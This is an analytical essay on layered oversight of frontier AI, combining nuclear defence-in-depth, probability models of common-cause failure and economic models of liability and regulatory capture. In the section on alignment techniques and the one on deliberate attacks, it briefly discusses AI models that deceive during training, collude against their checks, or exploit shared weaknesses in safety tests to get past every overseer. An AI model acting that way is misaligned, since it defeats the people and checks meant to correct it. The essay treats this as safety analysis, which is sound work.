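# Overseeing a dangerous technology through several independent routes: company safety work, audits, standards, liability, markets, whistleblowers and public authorities

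## What it means to rely on several routes of correction

Some technologies can badly hurt people who had no say in their use. Nuclear power and aviation are the standard examples, and many researchers and governments now add frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Societies control such technologies through oversight, which means looking for dangers and wrongdoing and making the responsible company correct them. Government regulators are the most familiar overseers, but company safety engineers, outside auditors, courts, insurers and journalists also do part of this work.

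How to divide that work is an old question in nuclear safety and is still open for AI. Twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most advanced models, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), an expert survey of the evidence. When the survey appeared in February 2026, most such efforts were voluntary, and no standardised outside audit checked whether companies kept to their plans.

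One school of thought holds that no single overseer should carry the job. Its starting point is the premise that the British psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, set out for doctors: people make mistakes even in the best organisations, so a safe system has to expect them. The same goes for overseers. A company's safety staff work under pressure to release the product. An auditor sees what the company chooses to show. A regulator may fall behind the technology, or may come to serve the industry it oversees, which political scientists call capture. A court usually arrives after the damage. Nobody knows beforehand which of them will fail in a given case. Safety should therefore rest on several routes of correction that fail for different reasons, so that a danger which slips past one runs into another. (A route of correction is any way by which people find out about a danger or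 wrongdoing and make the responsible company change.)

This is a stronger claim than "more oversight is better". A second auditor who uses the same checklist and is paid by the same client adds little to the first. Money and experts are also limited, and those used for a fifth route could have been used to make the first one excellent.

### The seven routes

For a problem to be corrected, someone has to learn of it (detection) and someone has to have the power to force a change (compulsion). The routes differ a good deal in how much of each they provide.

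| Route | Who acts | What they can know | What they can compel | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety work | The developer's own staff and board | The most: unreleased models, test results, internal plans | Whatever management accepts, including a cancelled release | Before and after harm |
| Independent testing and audit | Outside evaluators and auditors | What the company or the law gives them access to | Nothing alone; a law, contract or customer must act on the findings | Mostly before |
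| Technical standards | Engineers, standards bodies, industry groups | Known hazards; little about new ones | Nothing until a law, contract or court adopts the standard | Before |
| Liability | Injured people, their lawyers, courts | Internal documents, once a lawsuit is under way | Payment, up to what the company owns or has insured | After, though the threat works earlier |
| Markets and insurance | Customers, investors, insurers | Public information; insurers can ask for more | Lost business, dearer or refused cover | Before and after |
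| Whistleblowers and the press | Employees, journalists | Inside facts, often in fragments | Nothing directly; publicity moves others | Before and after |
| Public authorities | Regulators, prosecutors, legislators | What the law lets them demand and their staff can understand | Fines, orders, bans, within their legal powers | Before and after |

Only the company has both full information and full power to act, and it also has the most to lose from acting. The gap between the company and outsiders is widest for AI models that a developer uses only internally. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, where outsiders can learn very little about them. During that period, every other route depends on what the company discloses or an employee leaks.

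Routes therefore often work in sequence, which tends to be overlooked when they are described as catching what the others miss. An engineer who reports a danger needs somebody with the power to act on it, and if that person stalls, the report is wasted. *AI policy must fail gracefully*, a 2026 Asterisk essay in favour of spreading authority, uses the proposed American AI Whistleblower Protection Act as its example. Under the Act, an employee who has suffered retaliation could go to the Department of Labor, and then to a federal court if the department gave no final decision within 180 days. A hostile department could still rush out a bad decision on day 179, as the essay admits, but it could not hold up the complaint indefinitely.

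### Defence in depth

Engineers made the case for using several different safeguards against the same harm, a practice they call defence in depth, long before anyone applied it to AI companies. Mary Drouin (2016), in *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*, traces the idea to the trenches of the First World War. American nuclear officials adopted it in the 1950s. In a 1957 report, the Atomic Energy Commission argued that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public unless two further lines of defence also failed.

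The justification is ignorance. Engineers plan for every accident they can think of, and then something else may happen. Drouin, a manager at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), separates three properties of a well-layered plant, with cooling pumps as the example:

- Redundancy means having several pumps where one would do.
- Independence means giving each pump its own pipes and its own compartment.
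- Diversity means driving some pumps with motors and others with steam.

The engineers use "independence" to mean physical separation. In the strict sense, two safeguards are independent only if the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. Physical separation does not guarantee this, since two electric pumps at opposite ends of a plant will both stop in the same power cut. Diversity is meant to address this problem, and it is the property that matters most for the pluralist claim.

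The nuclear industry itself extended defence in depth from equipment, such as pumps, to institutions. In its report INSAG-27 (2017), the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, set out a version for organisations with a strong plant operator, a strong regulator and a strong set of other interested parties. These parties include suppliers, local communities, the media and civil society.

For AI, Bengio and colleagues use the term for a combination of "technical, organisational, and societal measures" at different stages of a model's development and use. They compare it to preventing infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together cut the risk sharply though none works every time. Some layers lie outside the AI model, such as controls on the reagents needed to make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues think the approach suits accidents, malfunctions and misuse, but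 may do less about diffuse harms such as the effects of AI on employment. Their definition also specifies that the safeguards are independent, which assumes something an overseer would need to establish.

### The Swiss cheese picture and what it leaves out

Most people first encounter defence in depth as a picture of a row of cheese slices. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub one evening in 1987, and James Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, an air-safety investigator, later suggested the cheese image.

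Each slice stands for a safeguard, such as an alarm, a procedure or a trained operator. In Reason's account, the holes keep opening, closing and moving, and an accident usually happens only when holes in many slices briefly line up. The holes come from active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are slips and rule-breaking by people at the controls, like the Chernobyl operators who switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers have left in the system, such as understaffing or an alarm nobody trusts, and they can lie dormant for years. Reason thought latent conditions were the better target because people can find and fix them before anything goes wrong.

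The Swiss cheese model is an attractive picture of oversight because an outside auditor or a worried employee may catch a dangerous ability in an AI system that rushed company testers miss. But it makes it look like bad luck when the holes line up. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whom Larouzee and Le Coze quote at length, objects that the model assumes the barriers are independent. If one cause opens a hole in every slice, which is called a common-cause failure, the number of slices hardly matters. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which compares seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven ways they can fail, notes that if all the techniques failed under the same conditions, combining them would add no protection.

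Larouzee and Le Coze defend Reason's Swiss cheese picture as a shared way of seeing accidents, and say he never meant it as a testable scientific model. They also point out that he drew other versions. One from 1993 has an extra arrow running from management decisions straight to the defences, which he added after reading accident reports such as the one on the space shuttle Challenger. The famous simplified drawing of 2000 has no such arrow. The arrow is essential for oversight because one group of managers with one budget can weaken every defence the company owns.

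The other omission is that layers change one another. Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) draws on decades of research into industrial safety in Denmark. He concluded from court reports on Bhopal, Chernobyl and the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge that such disasters happened because organisations had drifted towards the limits of safe operation under pressure to save money, not because independent failures had coincided. Redundancy helped to hide the drift, because when someone skips one check in a well-defended system, the other defences hold and nobody notices. How much risk one person can safely take then depends on which checks other people have already dropped. At Zeebrugge, the people responsible for loads, passenger numbers, schedules and docking each cut costs in their own area, and none of them could see the combined effect.

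Rasmussen found the same thing in the oversight of shipping. In the depressed market of the 1980s, competition neutralised both the insurers and the national authorities, while shipowners gained influence over the classification societies, the private bodies that inspect and certify ships. These overseers had separate owners and staff, but commercial pressure affected all of them. Rasmussen worked from accidents, so his cases don't show how often layers fail in this way or how many disasters they prevented, but they do show that we can't take independence for granted.

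### One authority, or courts and markets

If separate overseers can weaken together, it may be wiser to build one good one. The case for a single authority starts with competition. An AI company that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its next model. According to Lawfare, a legal and national-security publication, OpenAI responded to this pressure by shortening safety testing before release. Auditors who depend on the companies for work, and investors who want a quick return, feel the same pressure. A public body with power over all the competitors can change the rules for all of them at once, and it can order a project to stop. It also brings scarce experts together and makes clear who is responsible. Zeebrugge also supports this view, because no one there had the whole picture.

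Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a government would build a central AI regulator well. Regulators of complicated industries tend to defer to the firms, which know more. A central regulator would also give every profession that AI threatens, from law to medicine, a single place to lobby for protection. And Congress might underfund it, as Ball says it has underfunded the agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, despite support from both parties. Asterisk adds that such a regulator would be politically fragile, since the Trump administration rescinded its predecessor's executive order on AI within a week of taking office. These are serious reasons to expect a central regulator to disappoint, but they don't show who else would relieve the competitive pressure on companies.

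Others would rely mainly on liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes, and on the prices that follow from it. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the damage it prevents, and no official has to guess the right precautions in advance. Gabriel Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, would require AI developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own money, so it has good reason to examine developers closely, keep monitoring them and require fixes. Weil expects worse oversight from independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies with government credentials that would check developers against safety requirements, because in the main American proposals the developers would choose and pay them, much as securities issuers chose and paid credit-rating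 agencies before the 2008 crash.

The largest harms are a problem for this scheme because, beyond a certain size of loss, both the developer and its insurer are judgment-proof, meaning that they could not pay and so have too little reason to worry. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no insurer could cover a comparable AI disaster. Weil accepts this and keeps public oversight for extreme risks, so even this market-based scheme relies on more than one route. Ball objects to liability for a different reason. A fraud victim cannot sue the telephone company when the fraudster used a telephone, and Ball thinks that holding developers responsible for everything their customers do with a general-purpose technology would be just as unworkable.

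Pluralists disagree about how large a role the regulator should have. The IAEA wants it to be one of several strong parties, and to be strong regardless of the others. The NRC, itself a powerful regulator, says in its glossary entry *Defense in depth* that no single layer, "no matter how robust", should be relied on alone. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives government a smaller role, in which it would set the goals and license private regulators, from which companies would have to buy oversight. Ball would go further and replace a central regulator with competing private bodies authorised by government. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

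Ball's bargain strengthens certification by weakening liability, so whether the public benefits depends on the certifiers being better than the lawsuits they displace. Weil argues that keeping a market of verifiers honest takes a public body with the expertise to second-guess them and the independence to stand up to powerful firms, and that a government with such a body would need the verifiers much less. A pluralist system that tries to do without a strong regulator therefore still seems to need a fairly strong one to oversee the verifiers. Spreading authority also slows down good policy along with bad, as Asterisk concedes.

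Much of this quarrel turns on matters of fact, and four questions bring them out.

- Do the routes fail separately? An auditor, an insurer and a regulator who all rely on the same company test results can all be wrong together.
- Do they add up? A new route may replace an old one, as when a certificate buys protection from lawsuits, or may lead the people on the other routes to relax.
- Can they compel? A warning changes nothing until it reaches someone with power over the company.
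- Do they act in time? A lawsuit after a shipwreck can still compensate the families and frighten other shipowners. After a disaster too large for anyone to pay for, it may do neither.

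## Probability models of layered protection

The benefit of adding a fifth overseer to four depends mainly on whether the five fail independently. Simple probability models show how large this effect is, and that the number of objections needed to stop a project can matter as much as the number of overseers.

### When safeguards fail independently

Let p be the probability that a safeguard misses a danger. If a second safeguard is equally fallible and independent of the first, both miss the danger with probability p × p, and n such safeguards all miss it with probability pⁿ. Five independent safeguards that each miss one danger in ten will all miss a given danger with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

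In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai use the same arithmetic to compare one good safeguard, which fails once in 100 times, with ten poor ones, which each fail once in ten. If the poor safeguards fail independently, all ten will fail together once in 10 billion times. If they always fail together, they will all fail once in ten times, and the single good safeguard is the better choice.

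For oversight, p has to include failures at every step from finding a danger to forcing a change. An auditor may notice 80% of dangers, but if the client acts on only half of the findings, the audit corrects 40% of dangers and p is 0.6. Several routes can also depend on the same person. If five excellent investigators all report to one regulator who fails to act one time in ten, at least a tenth of the dangers go uncorrected, however many investigators are added.

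### Adding a shared cause

That regulator is a source of common-cause failure, and nuclear risk analysts have a simple way of counting such failures, the beta-factor model. It splits each safeguard's failures into two kinds. A share b (for beta) comes from a cause that strikes every safeguard at once. The remaining share, 1 − b, comes from the safeguard's own faults. All n safeguards fail if the shared cause strikes, which has probability bp, or if every one of them happens to fail by itself. When p is small, the total is about

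bp + ((1 − b)p)ⁿ

If each of the five safeguards has p = 0.1 and b is also 0.1, the probability that all five fail is 0.01 + 0.09⁵, or about 1 in 100. That is about a thousand times higher than the 1 in 100,000 for fully independent safeguards, even though nine in ten of each safeguard's failures are still independent of the others.

| Number of safeguards (p = 0.1) | All fail, if independent | All fail, if b = 0.1 | All fail, if b = 0.05 |
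|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 1.40% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 0.59% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.007% | 0.508% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0006% | 0.5008% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 1.00005% | 0.50007% |

The second safeguard reduces the risk a great deal and the third reduces it somewhat further, but after that the risk stays at about bp. Adding a sixth safeguard removes only about 0.05 per cent of the remaining risk, while halving b, or halving p for all the safeguards, removes about half of it.

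By this arithmetic, a single regulator that missed 1 danger in 100 would do as well as five overseers that each miss 1 in 10 and share a tenth of their failures. This doesn't show that anyone can build such a regulator, but pluralists can't claim a miss rate of 1 in 100,000 without first showing that b, the share of failures the overseers have in common, is close to zero.

A weaker safeguard can be a better addition than a stronger one if its failures overlap less with those of the existing safeguard. Suppose the existing safeguard misses 10% of dangers. If a second one also misses 10% but shares half its failures with the first, the two together miss about 5%. If the second instead misses 30%, but independently of the first, the two together miss 3%. Dung and Mai draw the same lesson for research funding and would often favour safety techniques that fail in unusual conditions over techniques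 that fail less often.

Engineers have estimated how often redundant systems fail together. Harden (2017), in *How Much Redundancy is too Much Redundancy?*, a presentation at NASA, assumed that one communication line on a spacecraft fails once in 1,000 times and applied nuclear-industry data on common-cause failure. If two lines failed independently, both would fail once in a million times. With the common-cause data, the estimate is once in 14,300 times for two lines, once in 59,500 for all five of five lines, and once in 76,900 for all six of six.

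Harden concluded that lines beyond the fourth bring only slight gains for their weight and cost. This conclusion depends partly on the presentation's choice to measure every gain against the failure rate of a single line. Eight lines cut the risk nearly sixfold compared with four, which a crew might think worth the added weight.

The extra lines still help because a shared cause often disables only some of them, whereas the beta-factor model assumes that it disables them all. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that American nuclear plants now mostly use more detailed models, such as the alpha-factor model, which estimates separately how often exactly two components fail together, exactly three, and so on. In the figures that Harden used, the share of failures that disables the whole group falls from 6.9% for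 groups of two to 0.4% for groups of eight. The same could be true of overseers. A misleading test report might fool the auditor and the insurer but not the engineer who ran the test. The beta-factor model therefore underestimates the value of an extra overseer whom the shared cause would usually spare, but is about right for one who relies on the same report as everyone else.

The nuclear records also show which causes tend to be shared. About 1.1% of all motor-driven pump failures disabled two pumps at once, compared with 3.5% of failures with environmental causes, such as heat, smoke and debris. Faults inside a component, such as wear, are less likely to affect other components. Jones (2025), of NASA's Ames Research Center, therefore recommends using different technologies and manufacturers and avoiding shared control, power or location. For overseers, the closest equivalents are probably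 separate sources of information and money, and methods that rely on different assumptions.

### Why testing rarely proves independence

We cannot measure b for very safe systems by testing the safeguards together and counting joint failures. Butler and Finelli (1991) showed why in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They studied a method for making software dependable enough to fly an aircraft, in which three separate teams each write a version of the same program and the computer uses the majority's answer. The system fails only when at least two versions are wrong on the same input.

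If each of the three versions fails on one input in a million (p = 0.000001) and the failures are independent, the chance that two fail on the same input is about 3p², or 3 in a trillion, because there are three possible pairs. At one input per second, the system would fail on about one in 100 million hour-long flights. If the failures are not assumed to be independent, the chance of failure per flight could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

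The range is so wide because the probability that two versions fail together is the product of their separate failure rates plus a correction for whatever the versions have in common. Engineers can estimate the product by testing each version alone. The correction is zero if the versions fail independently, but otherwise engineers can measure it only by observing joint failures. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. Engineers could run the system for 100 years and would most likely see no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would rate the system more than 300 times safer than it is.

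A test can disprove independence when joint failures are common, as Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of one program did, but it can't confirm independence when joint failures are very rare. Overseers presumably fail much more often than flight software, so careful records might reveal at least some of their joint failures. Butler and Finelli also point out that separate power supplies and good shielding make it reasonable to expect hardware to fail independently, but programming errors come from human reasoning, so two teams that never meet can still make the same mistake. This applies equally to auditors and regulators, whose errors also come from human reasoning.

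### How many objections should stop a project

Overseers also raise false alarms, which the formula pⁿ leaves out. Suppose five independent overseers each catch 40% of dangerous projects and wrongly object to 5% of safe ones. Their combined performance depends on how many must object to stop a project.

| Objections needed | Dangerous projects stopped | Safe projects wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
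| One, from a single overseer | 40% | 5% |
| One of five | 92% | 23% |
| Two of five | 66% | 2.3% |
| Three of five | 32% | 0.1% |
| All five | 1% | Almost none |

If one objection is enough to stop a project, a dangerous project gets through only when all five overseers miss it, which has probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. But a safe project then gets through only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), because any one overseer can block it by mistake. If a majority of three must object, false alarms almost disappear, but the panel catches fewer dangerous projects than a single overseer would. Requiring two objections catches more dangerous projects than a single overseer would, with fewer false alarms.

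The best rule also depends on how common dangerous projects are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 projects are dangerous. Requiring one objection instead of two would stop two or three more dangerous projects and about 200 more safe ones. The change is worthwhile only if letting a dangerous project through is at least 78 times as harmful as stopping a safe one. That ratio is quite plausible for a system that could help someone start an epidemic, but implausible for a chatbot that gives bad cooking advice.

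All these figures hold only if the overseers judge independently. If half of each overseer's misses came from one blind spot that all five shared, the one-objection rule would catch about 69% of dangerous projects, down from 92%. If the five always agreed, they would catch no more than one overseer would alone.

Economists found the same trade-off when they compared ways of organising firms and economies. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, start from the fact that people who judge projects reject some good ones and accept some bad ones. How these errors add up depends on how the organisation connects these people. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any one of several people can approve a project, even if another has rejected it. A hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but rejects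 more good ones.

The terms are easy to misapply to oversight. Five separate bodies that can each veto an AI model form a hierarchy, though they may sound like a polyarchy, because the model needs all five approvals. Five competing certifiers form a polyarchy if the developer needs a certificate from only one of them. With the catch rates used above, a developer that could try each certifier in turn would get 99% of its dangerous projects approved, because all five would have to object to block one (last row of the table). Weil's complaint about verifiers whom the developer chooses and pays concerns their incentives, but letting developers try one certifier after another would be a problem even if every certifier were honest.

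Two years later the same economists added committees to the comparison in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988). They worked out how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree, given that each additional evaluation costs something. The answers depend on the circumstances, so neither giving every member a veto nor using majority rule is always right.

Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication and overlap can make a government more reliable. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, the political scientist Larry Heimann (1993) extended Landau's theory to cover wrong approvals as well as wrong refusals, and applied it to NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle in 1986. NASA can launch a shuttle that it should have held back, or hold back one that was safe to fly. Adding an office that can veto a launch makes the first mistake rarer and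 the second more common, while adding one that can approve a launch on its own does the opposite. Anyone proposing redundancy therefore needs to specify which mistake it should prevent.

Challenger also shows why the stopping rule matters. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in the cold, but their objection could not stop the launch by itself, and their managers overruled them.

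In a later book, Heimann compared NASA with the US Food and Drug Administration and its handling of new AIDS drugs. Both agencies face demands to allow important technologies and to prevent any major accident. When a false alarm holds back a good drug, the company can lose profits and patients can die waiting.

### Seven alignment techniques, seven ways to fail

Some researchers have tried to find out how much real safeguards overlap without waiting for them to fail. In October 2025, Dung and Mai did this for their seven alignment techniques, judging all 49 combinations of technique and failure condition from published research and their own reasoning. They counted a condition against a technique if it brought a non-negligible chance of failure. The conditions were:

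- Cost, when safety is so expensive, or reduces performance so much, that developers do without it.
- Capability jumps, when AI becomes extremely capable or improves very suddenly.
- Early deception, when a model learns early in its training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
- Collusion, when AI systems that should check one another cooperate against people.
- Spillover, when training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
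- Hard judging, when checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Poor generalisation, when a model behaves well in training and badly in new situations.

| Technique | How it works | What may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they rate highly | Jumps, deception, spillover, hard judging, poor generalisation |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers, following written principles | The same, and collusion |
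| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | The same as for AI feedback |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | Jumps, collusion, spillover, hard judging, poor generalisation; perhaps cost |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change patterns inside the model linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception, poor generalisation |
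| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Cost; perhaps jumps and collusion |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AIs, then trains a better AI on the combined results | Cost, poor generalisation; perhaps deception and collusion |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are easy to adopt because they fit the way companies already train their models. They also share five of the seven weaknesses, which Dung and Mai attribute to this same fit. A company that stacks the three gets much less protection than three independent layers would provide. The layers that are easiest to combine may be easy to combine because they are alike, which is awkward for defence in depth.

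Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these weaknesses, but they cost so much that companies in a race would probably not pay for them. Dung and Mai think a publicly funded project might. They find debate and representation engineering the most promising pair. Debate could expose a deceptive model that representation engineering might miss, and representation engineering doesn't depend on a human judge who can follow the argument. But both rely on the model generalising well from its training, as do all the other techniques except Scientist AI. Nobody had shown debate working in a highly capable general system when Dung and Mai wrote, so the two might not be compatible.

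An analysis like this can't supply a value for b, because it shows only that two techniques are vulnerable to the same condition, not how likely the condition is or how often both would fail if it arose. Two techniques that struggle with deceptive models might be fooled by different deceptive models. The individual judgements are also uncertain, and the paper's summary table and text differ on three of them, including whether deception threatens iterated amplification. The paper also leaves out monitoring, safety tests and governance. Still, the method would transfer easily to institutions, with auditors, insurers and regulators listed down the side and conditions such as a shared funder or falsified test data across the top.

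### Unknown numbers and deliberate attacks

Nobody has measured p, the chance that an overseer of an AI company fails, or b, the share of those failures whose cause disables every overseer at once. The chance that all of them fail depends heavily on b. With five overseers and p = 0.1, all five fail in about 1 in 1,000 cases if b is 0.01, and in about 1 in 20 if b is 0.5. If both values of b are plausible, estimates of the risk can differ by a factor of 50.

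Better records would help, but even the nuclear industry has few recent ones. Ma and colleagues report that American plants recorded about 33 common-cause failures a year from 1997 to 2001 and about 3 a year from 2017 to 2020. This decline is good for safety but leaves less data for estimating b. AI oversight has no comparable database. The formulas also assume that adding a safeguard leaves the others unchanged, an assumption the political scientist Scott Sagan has disputed.

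When some dangers are hard for every overseer to spot, multiplying the overseers' average miss rates understates how often they all miss the same danger. Suppose there are five overseers and nine dangers in ten are easy to spot. Each overseer misses 2% of the easy dangers and 82% of the hard ones, which averages to 10% of all dangers. Multiplying the averages gives 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, as the share of dangers that all five miss. The actual share is about 3.7%, thousands of times higher, even if the overseers have separate owners, funders and data and fail independently on any given danger.

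These calculations treat dangers as if they arrived at random, like pump failures. But a hacker can look for an attack that every defence handles badly, and a company that wants to hide a fault can learn what its inspectors check. An AI system trained to score well on safety tests may also exploit weaknesses the tests share, even if nobody intends it. If an adversary in the five-overseer example above can pick out the hard cases, the chance of getting past all five rises from 3.7% to 0.82⁵, or about 37%.

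## Economic and organisational models of several overseers

Unlike a cooling pump, which runs the same with or without a backup, people react to one another. An inspector who knows that another agency will visit the same factory may skip it, and a company may take fewer precautions once it has hired an outside auditor. Economists and political scientists have built models of these reactions. Few of the models are based on real-world measurements, so we can't use them to estimate how large the reactions are, but they do show when a second overseer helps and when it makes things worse.

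### Why lawsuits and safety rules can work together

Lawsuits and safety rules both give companies a reason to be careful. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared them on four points: who knows more about the danger, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. He then modelled the first three mathematically in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Both papers appeared in journals in 1984.

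In the model, a company decides how much to spend on care, x. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. If an accident would do harm h, the expected cost to society is

x + p(x)h

The best level of care makes this sum as small as possible, and it is higher for companies that could do more harm. But a company facing only the threat of lawsuits minimises a different sum. It pays damages only if someone sues, which happens with probability q, and it can't pay more than its assets, y. Its own expected cost is therefore

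x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller)

If victims always sue and the company can always pay, the damages it expects to pay equal the harm it expects to cause, and it takes the right amount of care. If some victims don't sue or the company can't pay in full, it takes too little care.

A regulator can order a company to take care even if the company is poor or victims rarely sue. But Shavell assumes that each company knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only the range across all companies. The regulator therefore has to set one standard for everybody, which will be too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

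An example with two companies shows how the weaknesses can offset each other. Each company has a 10% chance of an accident each year if it takes no precautions. Basic precautions cost $1 million and cut the chance to 4%, while full precautions cost $3 million and cut it to 1%. An accident at company A would do $30 million of harm, and one at company B would do $200 million. Victims sue half the time, both companies could pay the full damages, and the regulator can't tell which company is which.

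| Policy | Company A | Company B | Total yearly cost, including expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | No precautions | Full precautions | $8.0 million |
| Basic standard alone | Basic | Basic | $11.2 million |
| Full standard alone | Full | Full | $8.3 million |
| Basic standard and liability | Basic | Full | $7.2 million |

Under liability alone, company A expects to pay for only half the harm it causes. It takes no precautions, because its expected damages are then $1.5 million a year, while basic precautions and the remaining damages would cost it $1.6 million. Company B's expected damages are so large that it takes full precautions even though half its victims never sue. A regulator working alone would have to require full precautions from both companies, which would waste money at company A. If the regulator instead requires basic precautions and liability still applies,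 company A has to take them, and company B goes further because it fears lawsuits.

Shavell proved that combining regulation with liability is best whenever lawsuits would still push some companies to take more care than a regulator acting alone would require. The regulator can then set a lower standard, because lawsuits make the most dangerous companies exceed it. In Shavell's example, companies could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and a regulator acting alone would require each to spend $86.12 on care. If the companies had $80,000 in assets and victims sued 90% of the time, the best minimum would fall to $70.

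The advantage disappears at both extremes. If every victim sued companies A and B, both would choose the right precautions without a standard. If each company owned only $100 million and victims still sued half the time, company B would no longer find full precautions worthwhile, so the regulator would do best to require them from both companies, and liability would add nothing. A frontier AI developer is probably near this second extreme for a catastrophe that would cost many times what it owns, but not for ordinary harms such as a leak of customers' data. The same developer may therefore need strict rules for catastrophic dangers and mainly lawsuits for ordinary harms.

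This suggests a risk in Dean Ball's proposal to protect certified AI developers from some lawsuits. If meeting the basic standard shielded company B from suits, B would take only basic precautions, and the yearly cost would rise from $7.2 million to $11.2 million. Shavell notes that under American law, complying with regulations generally does not protect companies from liability.

The regulator may also know things that companies don't. In an example from Shavell's extended model, the best minimum rises from $70 to $81 when the regulator knows that the danger is greater than companies think. A government with secret intelligence about biological weapons could know that an AI developer underestimates the danger. If companies overestimate the danger by enough, the best minimum is zero, since they already take more than enough care.

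Enforcing safety through the courts costs less than enforcing it through a regulator. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, points out that a court examines a company's precautions only if harm occurs, while a regulator has to check companies that may never have an accident. This saving matters little if the first accident is a catastrophe.

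### When companies can't predict the courts

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, asked what happens when companies don't know how much care the court will require.

Take company B again, and suppose that victims always sue and that full precautions always satisfy the court. If B is sure that the court will demand full precautions, it takes them, because they cost $3 million and basic ones have an expected cost of $9 million. But if B sees only a one-in-five chance that the court will demand them, the expected cost of basic precautions falls to $2.6 million, and B takes only those. Uncertainty can also lead a company that is almost careful enough to overspend so that it is sure of winning in court.

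Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson concluded that a regulatory minimum can correct the errors caused by uncertainty about how courts will rule. Like Shavell, they found that the minimum should be lower when it is combined with liability than when it is used alone. Their argument fits frontier AI well, because no developer can yet be sure what a court will count as reasonable care. It weakens as courts decide more cases and companies learn what to expect.

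### Splitting a regulator to prevent capture

These models assume an honest regulator. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) instead allows for officials who hide what they know in return for favours from the company. A government can guard against this by rewarding officials who report honestly, but the rewards cost money. Splitting the regulator's information and powers between two bodies can make such deals harder to strike and the rewards cheaper.

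Suppose, in a simpler case than Laffont and Martimort's, that a company would have to spend $100 million to fix a danger, and an official who reports it gains $60 million in pay and career prospects. If one official knows, the company can offer $70 million for silence and still save $30 million. If two officials know and either can force the repair, the company has to pay each of them more than $60 million, so silence costs more than the repair. In Laffont and Martimort's model, each regulator also sees only part of the company's private information and doesn't know what the other has found, which makes a secret bargain harder still. In practice, companies are more likely to offer future jobs than cash, but the same reasoning applies.

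The advantage of splitting a regulator in two depends on how the powers are divided. If the company needs approval from only one of the two regulators, it can buy whichever is cheaper, so the split makes capture easier. Letting a developer try one certifier after another creates the same danger. The two regulators may also share a boss or a career path, and then a company can win over both at once.

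Splitting information between two regulators also creates coordination problems. They may repeat each other's inspections, issue conflicting demands, or miss a danger that is visible only when their information is combined. If officials were incorruptible, a single regulator with all the information could do everything the pair could, without this waste. The case for splitting therefore depends on how serious the threat of capture is, and it is weakest for dangers that no one can recognise without all the information.

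### Duplication in government

Political scientists have argued about the same choice for half a century. Reformers of public administration traditionally saw overlapping agencies as waste. In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), Martin Landau answered that a government with no duplication fails whenever any one of its parts fails. Engineers had shown how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts, and Landau thought the US Constitution used a similar principle by dividing power among two chambers of Congress, separate courts and the states. Landau's argument relies on the engineers' assumption that the parts fail independently.

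Government agencies, unlike backup pumps, can adjust their effort in response to one another. Michael Ting (2003) modelled this in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*. In the model, a political leader decides how many agencies should work on a task, and the agencies then choose how hard to work. Duplication can help when every agency's aims differ from the leader's. It helps less if even one agency largely shares the leader's aims. Several agencies may then achieve less than one would, because each leaves the work to the others. Duplication may also be unnecessary if the leader can take the task away from an agency that performs badly.

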